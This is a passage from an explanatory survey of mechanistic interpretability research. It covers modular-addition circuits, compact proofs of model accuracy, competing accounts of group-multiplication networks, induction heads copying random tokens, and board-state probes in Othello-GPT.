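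As with the clock formula, the runners-up are a better test than accuracy, and a random guess at both would be right once in 231 tries. He et al. show the predicted peaks on a plot of the logits with squaring in place of ReLU. However, they trained their main network on all 529 pairs, so none of its inputs were new.

They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other activation functions, without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |*x*|, *x*² and *x*⁴, but dropped to 4.1% with *x* and 3.6% with *x*³. Random guessing would give 4.3%.

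They explain that ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|. When the neurons' phases are evenly spread, the contributions from *x* cancel across the network, leaving only those from |*x*|. An even function, which gives the same output for *x* and −*x*, can therefore replace ReLU. With an odd function such as *x*³, whose output changes only in sign when *x* becomes −*x*, all the useful contributions cancel.

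The failure with *x* is weak evidence, since no network can do modular addition without a nonlinear step. The contrast between *x*² and *x*³ is much more informative. If any nonlinear function would do, both should have worked, and if the network depended on the exact shape of ReLU, both should have failed. But He and colleagues call the result surprising, which suggests that the explanation came afterwards. Like circle isolation, the swap supports a claim about an altered network, here on inputs from its training data.

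A separate run, trained on 75% of the pairs, comes closer to being an example of predicting an intact network's behavior on held-out inputs. Since this network adds its two embeddings, 3 + 9 and 9 + 3 are the same input to it. A network that has only memorized its training data should therefore get a held-out pair right if it trained on the reverse of that pair, and fail otherwise. About 72% of held-out pairs should have their reverse in the training data. At the end of the memorization phase, the network got around 70% of the held-out pairs right, succeeding on those whose reverse it had trained on and failing on the rest. But making this prediction requires knowing only the network's architecture and that it has memorized its data, not how its trained weights compute sums.

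### Applying an account to another network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use the same abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency acts somewhat like a divisor. Its neurons respond to groups of numbers close together on that frequency's dial, and combining the groups from several frequencies identifies the right answer.

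McCracken and colleagues prove that, if the neurons follow clean waves at randomly chosen frequencies, the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They then tested this prediction by training clocks, pizzas and networks without attention on moduli of very different sizes, and the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. The exception is networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency. Adding either a learned embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

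However, knowing the abstract algorithm that networks share is not enough to identify a particular network's weak pairs. McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute the algorithm's steps in very different ways, and the factor that makes some pairs weak comes from those details. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that when a network received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, its neurons responded about equally to all pairs. Applying the pizza formula to such a network would wrongly predict that some differences are weak.

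Architecture also isn't always a reliable guide to whether a network learns a clock or a pizza. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that clocks became more common as it increased, but wider networks needed stronger attention to switch to clocks. After several tries, they obtained a pizza from a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, eight times the usual size. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had the clean circular embeddings that both formulas assume. To predict which pairs a new network finds hard, a researcher would therefore have to check that its embeddings are circular, find its frequencies, and measure how strongly its logits depend on the difference between the two numbers.

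## Proofs that cover every input of a small network

A formula that fits a network closely can still be wrong about some inputs because the network never follows it exactly, so a proof has to account for the difference. If the formula gives the right answer a higher score than any other by some margin, and the network's scores can't differ from the formula's by enough to close that margin, then the network must also give the right answer, even on an input nobody has tested.

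### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried proofs of this kind on 151 transformers that they had trained, from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no feed-forward layer. On average, the models got 99.92% of all sequences right.

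The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 31, 7 nearly all the attention goes to 50. In 49, 49, 49, 50, only about 53% of the attention goes to 50. Margins should therefore be smallest when several numbers are just below the maximum. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of sequences.

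To turn this mechanism into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote *verifiers*, programs that take a model's weights and return a lower bound on its accuracy. They proved that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights, so a mistaken interpretation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. They measured the length of a proof by how much arithmetic the verifier does, and compared 102 ways of constructing a proof.

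The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so the model must be right on 12, 50, 31, 7 if it is right on simpler sequences such as 12, 50, 12, 7 and 31, 50, 31, 7. The simpler sequences keep the largest and last numbers and use only one other. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. Their sub-cubic proofs also use the rest of the mechanism, including the finding that attention to a number depends on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence.

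| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof loses less than five percentage points and needs about four million times less arithmetic. The reduction in arithmetic grows with the length of the sequence. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences, far too many to run, but the formula for the amount of arithmetic in the cubic proof implies only about six times as much as for four numbers.

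The last two rows are for the same models and take about the same amount of computation. The trick applies to sums of two terms that depend on the same number. A simple verifier finds the worst case for each term separately, as if that number could have two values at once. The trick mostly avoids this. A weak guarantee can therefore come from a clumsy proof as well as from a poor understanding of the model. Understanding still matters, because among the sub-cubic proofs that replace the attention scores with a simple pattern, the guarantee was generally tighter for models that followed the pattern more closely.

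Ordinary testing would estimate the accuracy better than the shorter proofs do. A random sample of 10,000 sequences would contain about eight errors and give the accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, without any knowledge of the mechanism. But a random sample is little help in predicting how the model will handle an input that someone else chooses, perhaps to make it fail. A proof identifies particular sequences on which the model can't fail.

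### Why small errors ruin a guarantee

Every mechanism leaves some of the network's activity unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle to short proofs *compounding structureless error*. Each unexplained part may be tiny, but if the parts have no known pattern, a proof has to cover the case where they all push toward the wrong answer at once.

In an invented example, a formula puts the right answer's score 3 above the next-highest score on every input. The network also has some small unexplained terms, and each one raises or lowers this lead by 0.1 on each input, as if by coin flip.

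| Unexplained terms | Typical combined effect | Worst case | Lead that a proof can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | none |

With 100 terms, the network would still be right on about 99.8% of inputs because the terms mostly cancel, but the proof would not guarantee a correct answer on any of them. The terms' typical combined effect grows with the square root of their number, while the worst case grows in proportion to the number itself.

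The problem gets worse with depth because worst-case error factors multiply from layer to layer. If each of five layers could at worst triple the error it receives, a proof would have to allow for an error 243 times the original, even if the layers normally leave errors about the same size.

The real models' attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a simple pattern approximates the product very well. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. They also tried a cruder method of limiting the effect of the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head. The guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, even though this path contributes almost nothing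 to the models' performance.

### Modular addition as an area under a curve

*Modular addition without black-boxes* extends the approach to a feed-forward layer, which Gross and colleagues' models lacked. It examines networks that add modulo 59 using the pizza algorithm, in which the feed-forward layer doubles an angle.

The paper's explanation of the doubling treats the layer as a way of estimating an area with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase φ sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and the input and the candidate answer *c* together set the height. With infinitely many neurons, the total for one frequency would be the integral

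∫ ReLU(cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)) cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

taken over a full turn. This is the clock formula's score for *c*, apart from the constant, and the pizza factor then multiplies it.

The real layer has 512 neurons, so its total is slightly off. The paper separates out a linear part of the layer, which is easy to handle, and shows that the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. The widths and positions of the rectangles therefore limit the error for every *a*, *b* and *c* at once. Computing this limit takes a single pass through the neurons instead of running the network on each of the 3,481 pairs.

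For the paper's main network, the limit on the error is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The actual error is only 3% to 5%. Much of the gap arises because the calculation ignores that a stretch with too many rectangles partly offsets a neighboring stretch with too few. The guarantee also covers only the layer's output, so it doesn't establish that the right answer always gets the highest score.

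The paper also works out how waves at twice the main frequencies, which Zhong and colleagues had noticed in their pizza network, make up for the weak pairs. In most neurons, the second-strongest wave has twice the frequency of the strongest, and it adds a term proportional to −cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)) cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) to the logits. The term helps the right answer most when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza factor is close to zero, so a calculation from the main frequencies alone would overestimate how weak these pairs are. The term is also why the clock formula explains 98% of the variance in this network's logits and the pizza formula only 86%, even though the main waves follow the pizza algorithm.

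### Two explanations of the same network

Proofs have also helped to settle a disagreement about how networks combine rearrangements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin their paper on explanatory virtues with this disagreement. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives the same result as a single one of the 120, so they form a group. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the combined one, which gives 14,400 possible inputs.

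Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The rotations in modular addition are a simple case. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate *c* by how close the product is to the matrix for *c*.

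The evidence included several successful ablations. Scores computed from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the main network's logits. Removing those two representations raised the loss to 7.60, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing. Replacing the hidden layer's activity with exact matrix entries cut the loss by 70%.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same type of network on the same task and found no matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case that tracks only whether a rearrangement is odd or even. It proposed that neurons test whether a rearrangement belongs to a *coset*, a set of rearrangements such as "all those that move object 1 to place 5".

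A neuron can run this test with one addition. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place, and the second fills place 5 from some place. Object 1 ends up in place 5 only if these two places are the same. The neuron gives each place a number (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4) for one rearrangement and its negative for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. A nonzero sum rules out "object 1 in place 5". Twenty-five such tests, one for each object and place, are enough to identify the answer.

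Stander and colleagues also had successful ablations. Removing every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks, and the other two fell only to 99% and 98%. The researchers also altered the networks in ways that followed from their account:

- Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the numbers from canceling, and accuracy fell to 0%.
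- Reversing both signs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%.
- ReLU discards negative sums, so replacing it with the absolute value should make the test cleaner. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

They argued that if the network were multiplying matrices, there would be no reason to expect the last result. They also pointed out that scoring each candidate by the number of cosets it shares with the right answer gives scores that correlate with those from the matrices, so much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted both accounts.

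In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the explanations into proofs. They trained 100 networks on the same task and wrote a verifier based on cosets. For every network, it could guarantee only that accuracy was at least 0%, although the networks' true accuracy averaged 100%. The coset account describes when a neuron's two numbers cancel, but not how large their sum is otherwise, and it includes little about the output weights. The verifier had to assume the worst case for everything the account left open. The representation account was also incomplete, since Chughtai and colleagues hadn't worked out how the neurons do the multiplication, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from it either.

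They found that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. In the most common case, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of points, 25 in all, and every neuron measures the points along the same direction. If a network followed this description exactly, the right answer would lead by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, so a verifier could check the idealized network by running it once. It would then only need to bound how far the real network departs from the ideal.

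This verifier guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The guaranteed accuracy was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks worked differently. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others the neurons didn't share a direction. Among the 55% of networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

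Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The new account also explains this difference, because the first representation needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100. But the data on how often networks learn each one were already public, so the account explained a known result rather than predicting a new one.

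An account can therefore pass many ablation tests and still be too loose to guarantee anything about the network's behavior. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. Such tests can refute a mechanism, but passing them is weaker support than it seems. A guarantee of 0% is also only weak evidence against an account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have been needlessly pessimistic, and the coset account did capture something real about the neurons.

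### Larger models

All these proofs are about single-layer networks whose tasks have a complete mathematical description. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated compact proofs highly as a way to evaluate explanations, but wrote that nobody yet knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models. Larger models are noisier, partly because many features share the same neurons.

Better interpretations may not be enough to solve this. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up from layer to layer, in which case a short proof could not rely on one. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of how errors typically combine. In the invented example with 100 unexplained terms, such an estimate would be close to the true 99.8%, but it would not rule out a failure on any particular input.

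## Induction heads copying random token sequences

The networks in the previous three sections did small mathematical tasks for which researchers could write down the right answer to every input. Nobody can fully explain how language models predict ordinary text, but researchers understand one part of these models, called induction heads, well enough to predict behavior on text unlike anything in the training data. Induction heads locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more likely prediction.

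### How two heads copy a sequence

Suppose a model reads the words "lamp frog nine door lamp". If the sequence is starting again, the next word is "frog". Elhage and colleagues studied a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. They found that it makes this kind of prediction using one head from each layer.

1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each position to the next. The position of "frog" then carries a mark meaning that the token before it was "lamp".
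2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "lamp" searches the earlier positions for a mark that matches "lamp", and finds it at "frog".
3. The induction head attends to "frog" and raises the logit of "frog" as the next token.

If no earlier position has a matching mark, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

A one-layer model can't do this. How strongly a head attends from one position to another depends only on what those two positions hold. Before the first layer has run, the position of "frog" holds nothing about "lamp". Once the previous-token head has added its mark, the induction head's attention score from position *i* to position *j* is roughly

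*s*(*i*, *j*) = *e*(*x*(*i*)) · *M* · *e*(*x*(*j* − 1)),

where *x*(*i*) is the current token, *x*(*j* − 1) is the token just before position *j*, and *e* is the embedding. The matrix *M* comes from multiplying together weights from the two heads. If *M* gives a high score whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to whatever followed the current token last time. A second matrix determines how attending to a token changes the logits. For copying, it has to raise the logit of that same token.

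Elhage and colleagues could calculate both matrices from the weights, without running the model on any text. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has around 2.5 billion entries, so the researchers summarized each one by its eigenvalues. In the first matrix, a positive eigenvalue roughly corresponds to a group of tokens that match one another. In the second, it roughly corresponds to a group that promote one another. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but in the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had chosen these heads because their weights interacted strongly with those of the previous-token head, but a strong interaction could just as well have been negative.

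This is good evidence of matching and copying, but not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy. But if both matrices work for nearly every token, the model should be able to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

### The random-token test

Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a random sequence repeated three times. From the second repetition on, the induction heads attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as the mechanism implies.

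Knowing which words tend to go together doesn't help predict random tokens, and neither does simpler copying. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads seemed to do some copying, by raising the probability of tokens that had already appeared and could plausibly come next. After a random sequence of 100 different tokens, all 100 have appeared and are equally plausible.

The researchers did not make this prediction from the weights alone. In their paper, they first measure how the heads' weights interact, then look at where the heads attend in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, then turn to random tokens, and finally check the eigenvalues. The published evidence is only a picture of where the heads attended on one sequence, which is less informative than a count of how often the model's output was right.

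Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the test into a measurement and applied it to 34 transformers. They used two scores, both calculated on random tokens:

- The *prefix-matching score* is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the token that should come next if the sequence repeats.
- The *copying score* measures how far the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

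The models ranged from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer developed induction heads, but the ordinary one-layer models never did. One head in the largest model scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. A head that spread its attention evenly over a few hundred earlier tokens would score below 0.01 on prefix matching, so 0.75 can't be an accident, even in a model with 1,600 heads. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum reported that he applied the same criterion to publicly available models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

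### A definition that already contains the result

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as any head that does prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens, so "induction heads copy random tokens" is true by definition, whatever the mechanism. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers used the random-token test to find the heads, so it can't also confirm a prediction about them.

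"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated random tokens because analyzing weights is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers. In small attention-only models, the paper found that scores based on this behavior correlate well with measures calculated from the weights. A researcher could therefore identify the heads in those models from the weights and predict copying before running the model on any random tokens. The claim that the same mechanism produces the scores in larger models rests mostly on analogy with the small ones.

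Two models that both copy random sequences may use different mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an alternative in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then attends one position further along. The models in their own study can't do this because they don't store positions in the residual stream. Both mechanisms would pass the random-token test, but they would need different repairs if something went wrong.

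One of their experiments does test the mechanism without relying on the definition. A one-layer model can't form induction heads because a position's *key*, the information that other positions search, can't include the token before it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the keys of neighboring positions:

new key(*j*) = *a* · key(*j*) + (1 − *a*) · key(*j* − 1),

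where training sets *a* separately for each head. If the explanation is right, a one-layer model with this change should suddenly get better at using earlier text during training, as deeper models do. That is what happened, and the improvement also came earlier in two-layer models. Had the benefit come from depth in general, blending the keys shouldn't have helped a model with only one layer. This prediction is about what a new network will learn, so it doesn't show how an existing network will treat new inputs, but it follows from the mechanism and could easily have failed.

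Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described another check in a comment on the paper. His group replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealized rules, then measured how much of the performance lost by removing each head the rule recovered. For the previous-token head, the rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that matched the current token, and attended to the first token if there was no match, recovered about 65%. Letting the rule also match the last two tokens recovered another 10%. A researcher who assumed that induction heads match only one token would therefore sometimes predict incorrectly, most obviously when a token occurs more than once.

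### Sequences with repeated tokens

In the sequence 7 3 9 3 5, the number 3 is followed once by 9 and once by 5. If the sequence starts again and the model has reached 7 3, the next number should be 9. A head that matches only the current token matches both earlier 3s equally well, so it splits its attention between 9 and 5. A head that matches the last two tokens attends only to the 9, because nothing else followed 7 3.

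| Sequence so far | Right answer | Head that matches one token | Head that matches two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 3 9 3 5, 7 3 | 9 | 9 and 5 equally | 9 |
| 7 3 9 3 5, 7 3 9 3 | 5 | 9 twice as much as 5 | 5 |
| 1 7 3 9 2 7 3 5, 1 7 3 | 9 | 9 and 5 equally | 9 and 5 equally |

In the second row, the copy has added another 3 followed by 9, so the one-token head now favors the wrong answer. If nothing else in the model corrected this, the model would alternate between 9 and 3 indefinitely. In the third row, matching two tokens isn't enough either, and the head would have to match three.

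These errors would be stronger evidence for the mechanism than correct copying, because a model that copied by counting positions (outputting the third number after the second, for example) would copy every row correctly.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, worked out this limit in general. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* tokens. They describe a copying algorithm that finds the earlier occurrence of the last *n* tokens and outputs the token that followed, and they prove that a two-layer transformer can carry it out. The algorithm copies perfectly as long as no *n*-gram occurs twice in the input. For a random string of length *L* from an alphabet of *D* letters, the probability of a repeated *n*-gram is less than

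*L*² / *Dⁿ*.

For 300 random letters from an alphabet of 26, this limit is about 20% if the algorithm matches four letters and 0.8% if it matches five. Matching a few more tokens therefore makes random strings almost entirely safe, so they are a poor way to find out how many tokens a model matches.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy strings, then tested them on strings containing duplicated *n*-grams. Copying failed when the duplicated stretch was too long, which is evidence that the models find the next token by matching a limited number of preceding tokens rather than by tracking position. But these models were trained specifically to copy, and the paper's proof shows only that a transformer *could* use such a lookup. The researchers inferred from the failures that the trained models do something similar, and had not first determined the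 match length from the weights.

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Transformers got gradually worse as the test strings grew toward 1,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to zero almost immediately for an LSTM and Mamba, which carry a fixed amount of memory from token to token. The researchers prove that such models must eventually fail, because their memory can't hold an arbitrarily long string. But the proof probably doesn't explain why they failed so early, because by the paper's estimate, a memory of 1,000 ordinary floating-point numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

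The same ambiguity appears in a milder form in language models trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the Harry Potter paragraph before and after induction heads developed. In that paragraph, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. After the heads developed, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter", because it predicted "Dursley" again. General improvement from training would not explain why the model got worse on the word that breaks the pattern. However, the researchers noticed this while looking through a single passage, and they present it as an illustration.

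Elhage and colleagues had already identified a different kind of error from the weights of one-layer models. When an attention head at "in" or "at" attends back to "keep", what it adds to the logits depends only on "keep". If it promotes "mind" to complete "keep in mind" and "bay" to complete "keep at bay", it must also promote "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". They found many such examples in the weights. They did not measure how much these errors worsened the model's predictions, and other heads may correct some of them.

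### Better copying with fewer induction heads

In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that ordinary transformers got worse at copying as the repeated sequence grew longer, although the induction rule also implies that the distance between the two copies doesn't matter. They gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a random sequence repeated once and measured the loss on the second half. When each half had 1,024 tokens, a transformer with full attention had a loss of 13.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in a million for the right token. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, about one in 49,000, would produce a loss of 10.8.

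Repeated tokens can't be the main reason for the poor copying. With a vocabulary of about 49,000, only around 2% of the tokens in a random half of this length would appear in it more than once. The sequence also wasn't too long for the model, since it fitted within the training length. The same kind of model had 13 to 15 induction heads in a test on sequences totalling 128 tokens. Anyone who found those heads and relied on the rule would have wrongly predicted good copying at 2,048 tokens.

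Godey and Artzi also trained models with an extra component, the copy-paste head, just before the output. It chooses positions in the earlier text and copies the tokens there. The model's probability for a token *v* is then

*p*(*v*) = (1 − λ) · *p*(*v* from the usual output) + λ · *p*(*v* from copying),

where the model calculates λ afresh at each step. The training is the same as for an ordinary language model, with no labels showing when to copy.

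With this component, both the full-attention model and a hybrid model, in which only some of the layers can attend to the whole text, predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. Yet in the 128-token test, the copy-paste models had only four induction heads among their ordinary attention heads, less than a third as many as the models that copied worse. Godey and Artzi counted a head as an induction head if, on average, it gave more than 0.3 of its attention to the right token.

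Good copying of random tokens doesn't show which part of a model did the copying, and the number of induction heads in a model is a poor predictor of how well it copies. But the copy-paste head follows much the same rule as an induction head. To point to the right position, it needs information about what came before that position, which the rest of the network presumably still supplies. Predictions that depend only on the rule, such as that a model will copy nonsense, still hold for the new models, but predictions about the circuit, such as which heads a researcher would have to remove to stop the copying, might not.

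### Separate heads for tokens and concepts

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of induction head in four ordinary language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. *Token induction heads* copy the next token, as in the small models. *Concept induction heads* copy a whole word or name, even if it consists of several tokens. Similarly, a person has to copy a string of random letters one at a time, but can copy an English phrase by remembering what it means.

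Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. Llama-2-7b, one of the four models, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy. Its concept heads attend to "ane", where the model has processed the whole word and can represent its meaning.

To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a random sequence appeared twice, with more material after the first copy. They took each head's output at the end of the second copy and inserted it into a run whose first half had different random tokens. When the added material was random tokens, a head scored as a token copier if this raised the probability of the first one. When it was a name of several tokens, a head scored as a concept copier if this raised the probability of the name's *second* token, which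 suggests that the head carried the whole name. Heads' effects on the second token of a random string were at most a third as large. The highest-scoring token copiers and concept copiers were mostly different heads.

They then ablated each group by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over ordinary text. The model had to read a list of ten words and produce either the same words or a transformed version of them. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

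| Task | Concept heads ablated | Token heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | little change | fails |
| Copy English words | little change | little change |
| Put English words in capitals | little change | little change |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | gets worse | little change |

The failure on random tokens is the least surprising result, because Feucht and colleagues chose the token heads for their ability to copy random tokens. The results on the other tasks are more informative. Translation did not suffer when the token heads were ablated, whereas it should have suffered if the ablation had simply damaged the model. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, as expected if it can copy them by either route.

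When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a passage, the models began to paraphrase. Llama-2-7b kept the meaning of a literary sentence but rearranged its phrases, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a brain injury can make someone read "canary" as "parrot". They picked the number of heads to show the effect without stopping the copying altogether.

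The separation between token heads and concept heads isn't complete. Some heads in Llama-2-7b attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word. When all the words in a task were single tokens, ablating concept heads still hurt translation more than exact copying, but the difference was smaller. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b than in the other three models. This may be partly because Pythia-6.9b was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion.

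### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning usually means learning a task from examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues defined it more broadly, as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, and argued that induction heads may be responsible for most of it, even in large models.

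Their first argument is about timing. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 during the same short period early in training when induction heads developed. (A difference of 0.4 means that the right token typically gets about one and a half times the probability at the 500th position that it gets at the 50th.) But something else could have caused both changes. For example, the models may have been learning to combine heads from different layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots from all of training for the larger models, so a coincidence in timing is less striking.

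Ablations provide better evidence. Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time from small attention-only models and found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They did the same in small models with feed-forward layers, but those results are harder to interpret because removing a head can disturb later neurons that don't normally depend on what it does. They had no ablations for the larger models, so the evidence there was only correlational. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong for small attention-only models and medium for the others.

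"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" argues that heads which copy random tokens could also do more complicated things, and gives examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head that passed the random-token test also attended to the corresponding words in translations between English, French and German. Another handled a made-up task in which each line's label depended on the categories of its words, so that a month followed by an animal was always labeled 0. This head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category. These examples make the claim more plausible but can't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

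When Feucht and colleagues removed the heads that were best at copying tokens, translation stayed almost intact, so the heads that matter most for random tokens are not the ones that matter most for translation. They suggest that concept heads may be more important for in-context learning in general. The larger claim could still be right if concept heads count as induction heads, but then copying random tokens is the wrong way to identify the heads responsible.

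Extending the rule in this way also makes it less useful for prediction. The literal rule gives a definite answer for any sequence in which the current token has occurred exactly once before. In the looser form that Olsson and colleagues propose for large models, the head matches the current token to something similar earlier in the sequence and promotes something similar to what followed. A researcher could predict an output from this form only by first knowing what counts as similar in the model, which the random-token test does not show.

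## Board-state representations in Othello-playing models

Induction heads follow a known rule that leads from a model's input to its output. In models trained on the board game Othello, researchers understand an intermediate result, the position on the board, much better than the steps before and after it. They can use it to predict how an edited model behaves on impossible boards, but not when an ordinary model will make a mistake.

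Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color. The player with more discs at the end wins.

### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move. Each game was a list of squares in the order the players filled them, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty. The researchers didn't give the model the rules, the shape of the board or the color of any disc. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games between experts.

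On held-out games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games. The rate for an untrained model was 93.29%.

To check whether the model had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another version on random games without the opening move C5, one of only four possible openings. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the illegal-move rate rose only to 0.02%. Even if only a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and all the errors occurred in those games, their error rate would be about 0.08%. Memorized move sequences therefore can't explain the result. Not all the boards were new, however, because different sequences can lead to the same board.

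However, requiring only that the model's top choice be legal is a lenient standard. A model that fails to predict one of ten legal moves can still meet it.

### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues next trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

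To find out whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited the board inside the model and checked whether its moves changed to match:

1. They ran the model on a partial game and read the board from the activations at the latest move.
2. They chose one square and a new state for it, for example turning a white disc on E6 black.
3. From a middle layer, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read the new board. Each step was *x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *x* is the list of activations, *L* is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and *α* is the step size.
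4. They repeated the adjustment at every later layer, because those layers still received unedited information and partly restored the original disc.
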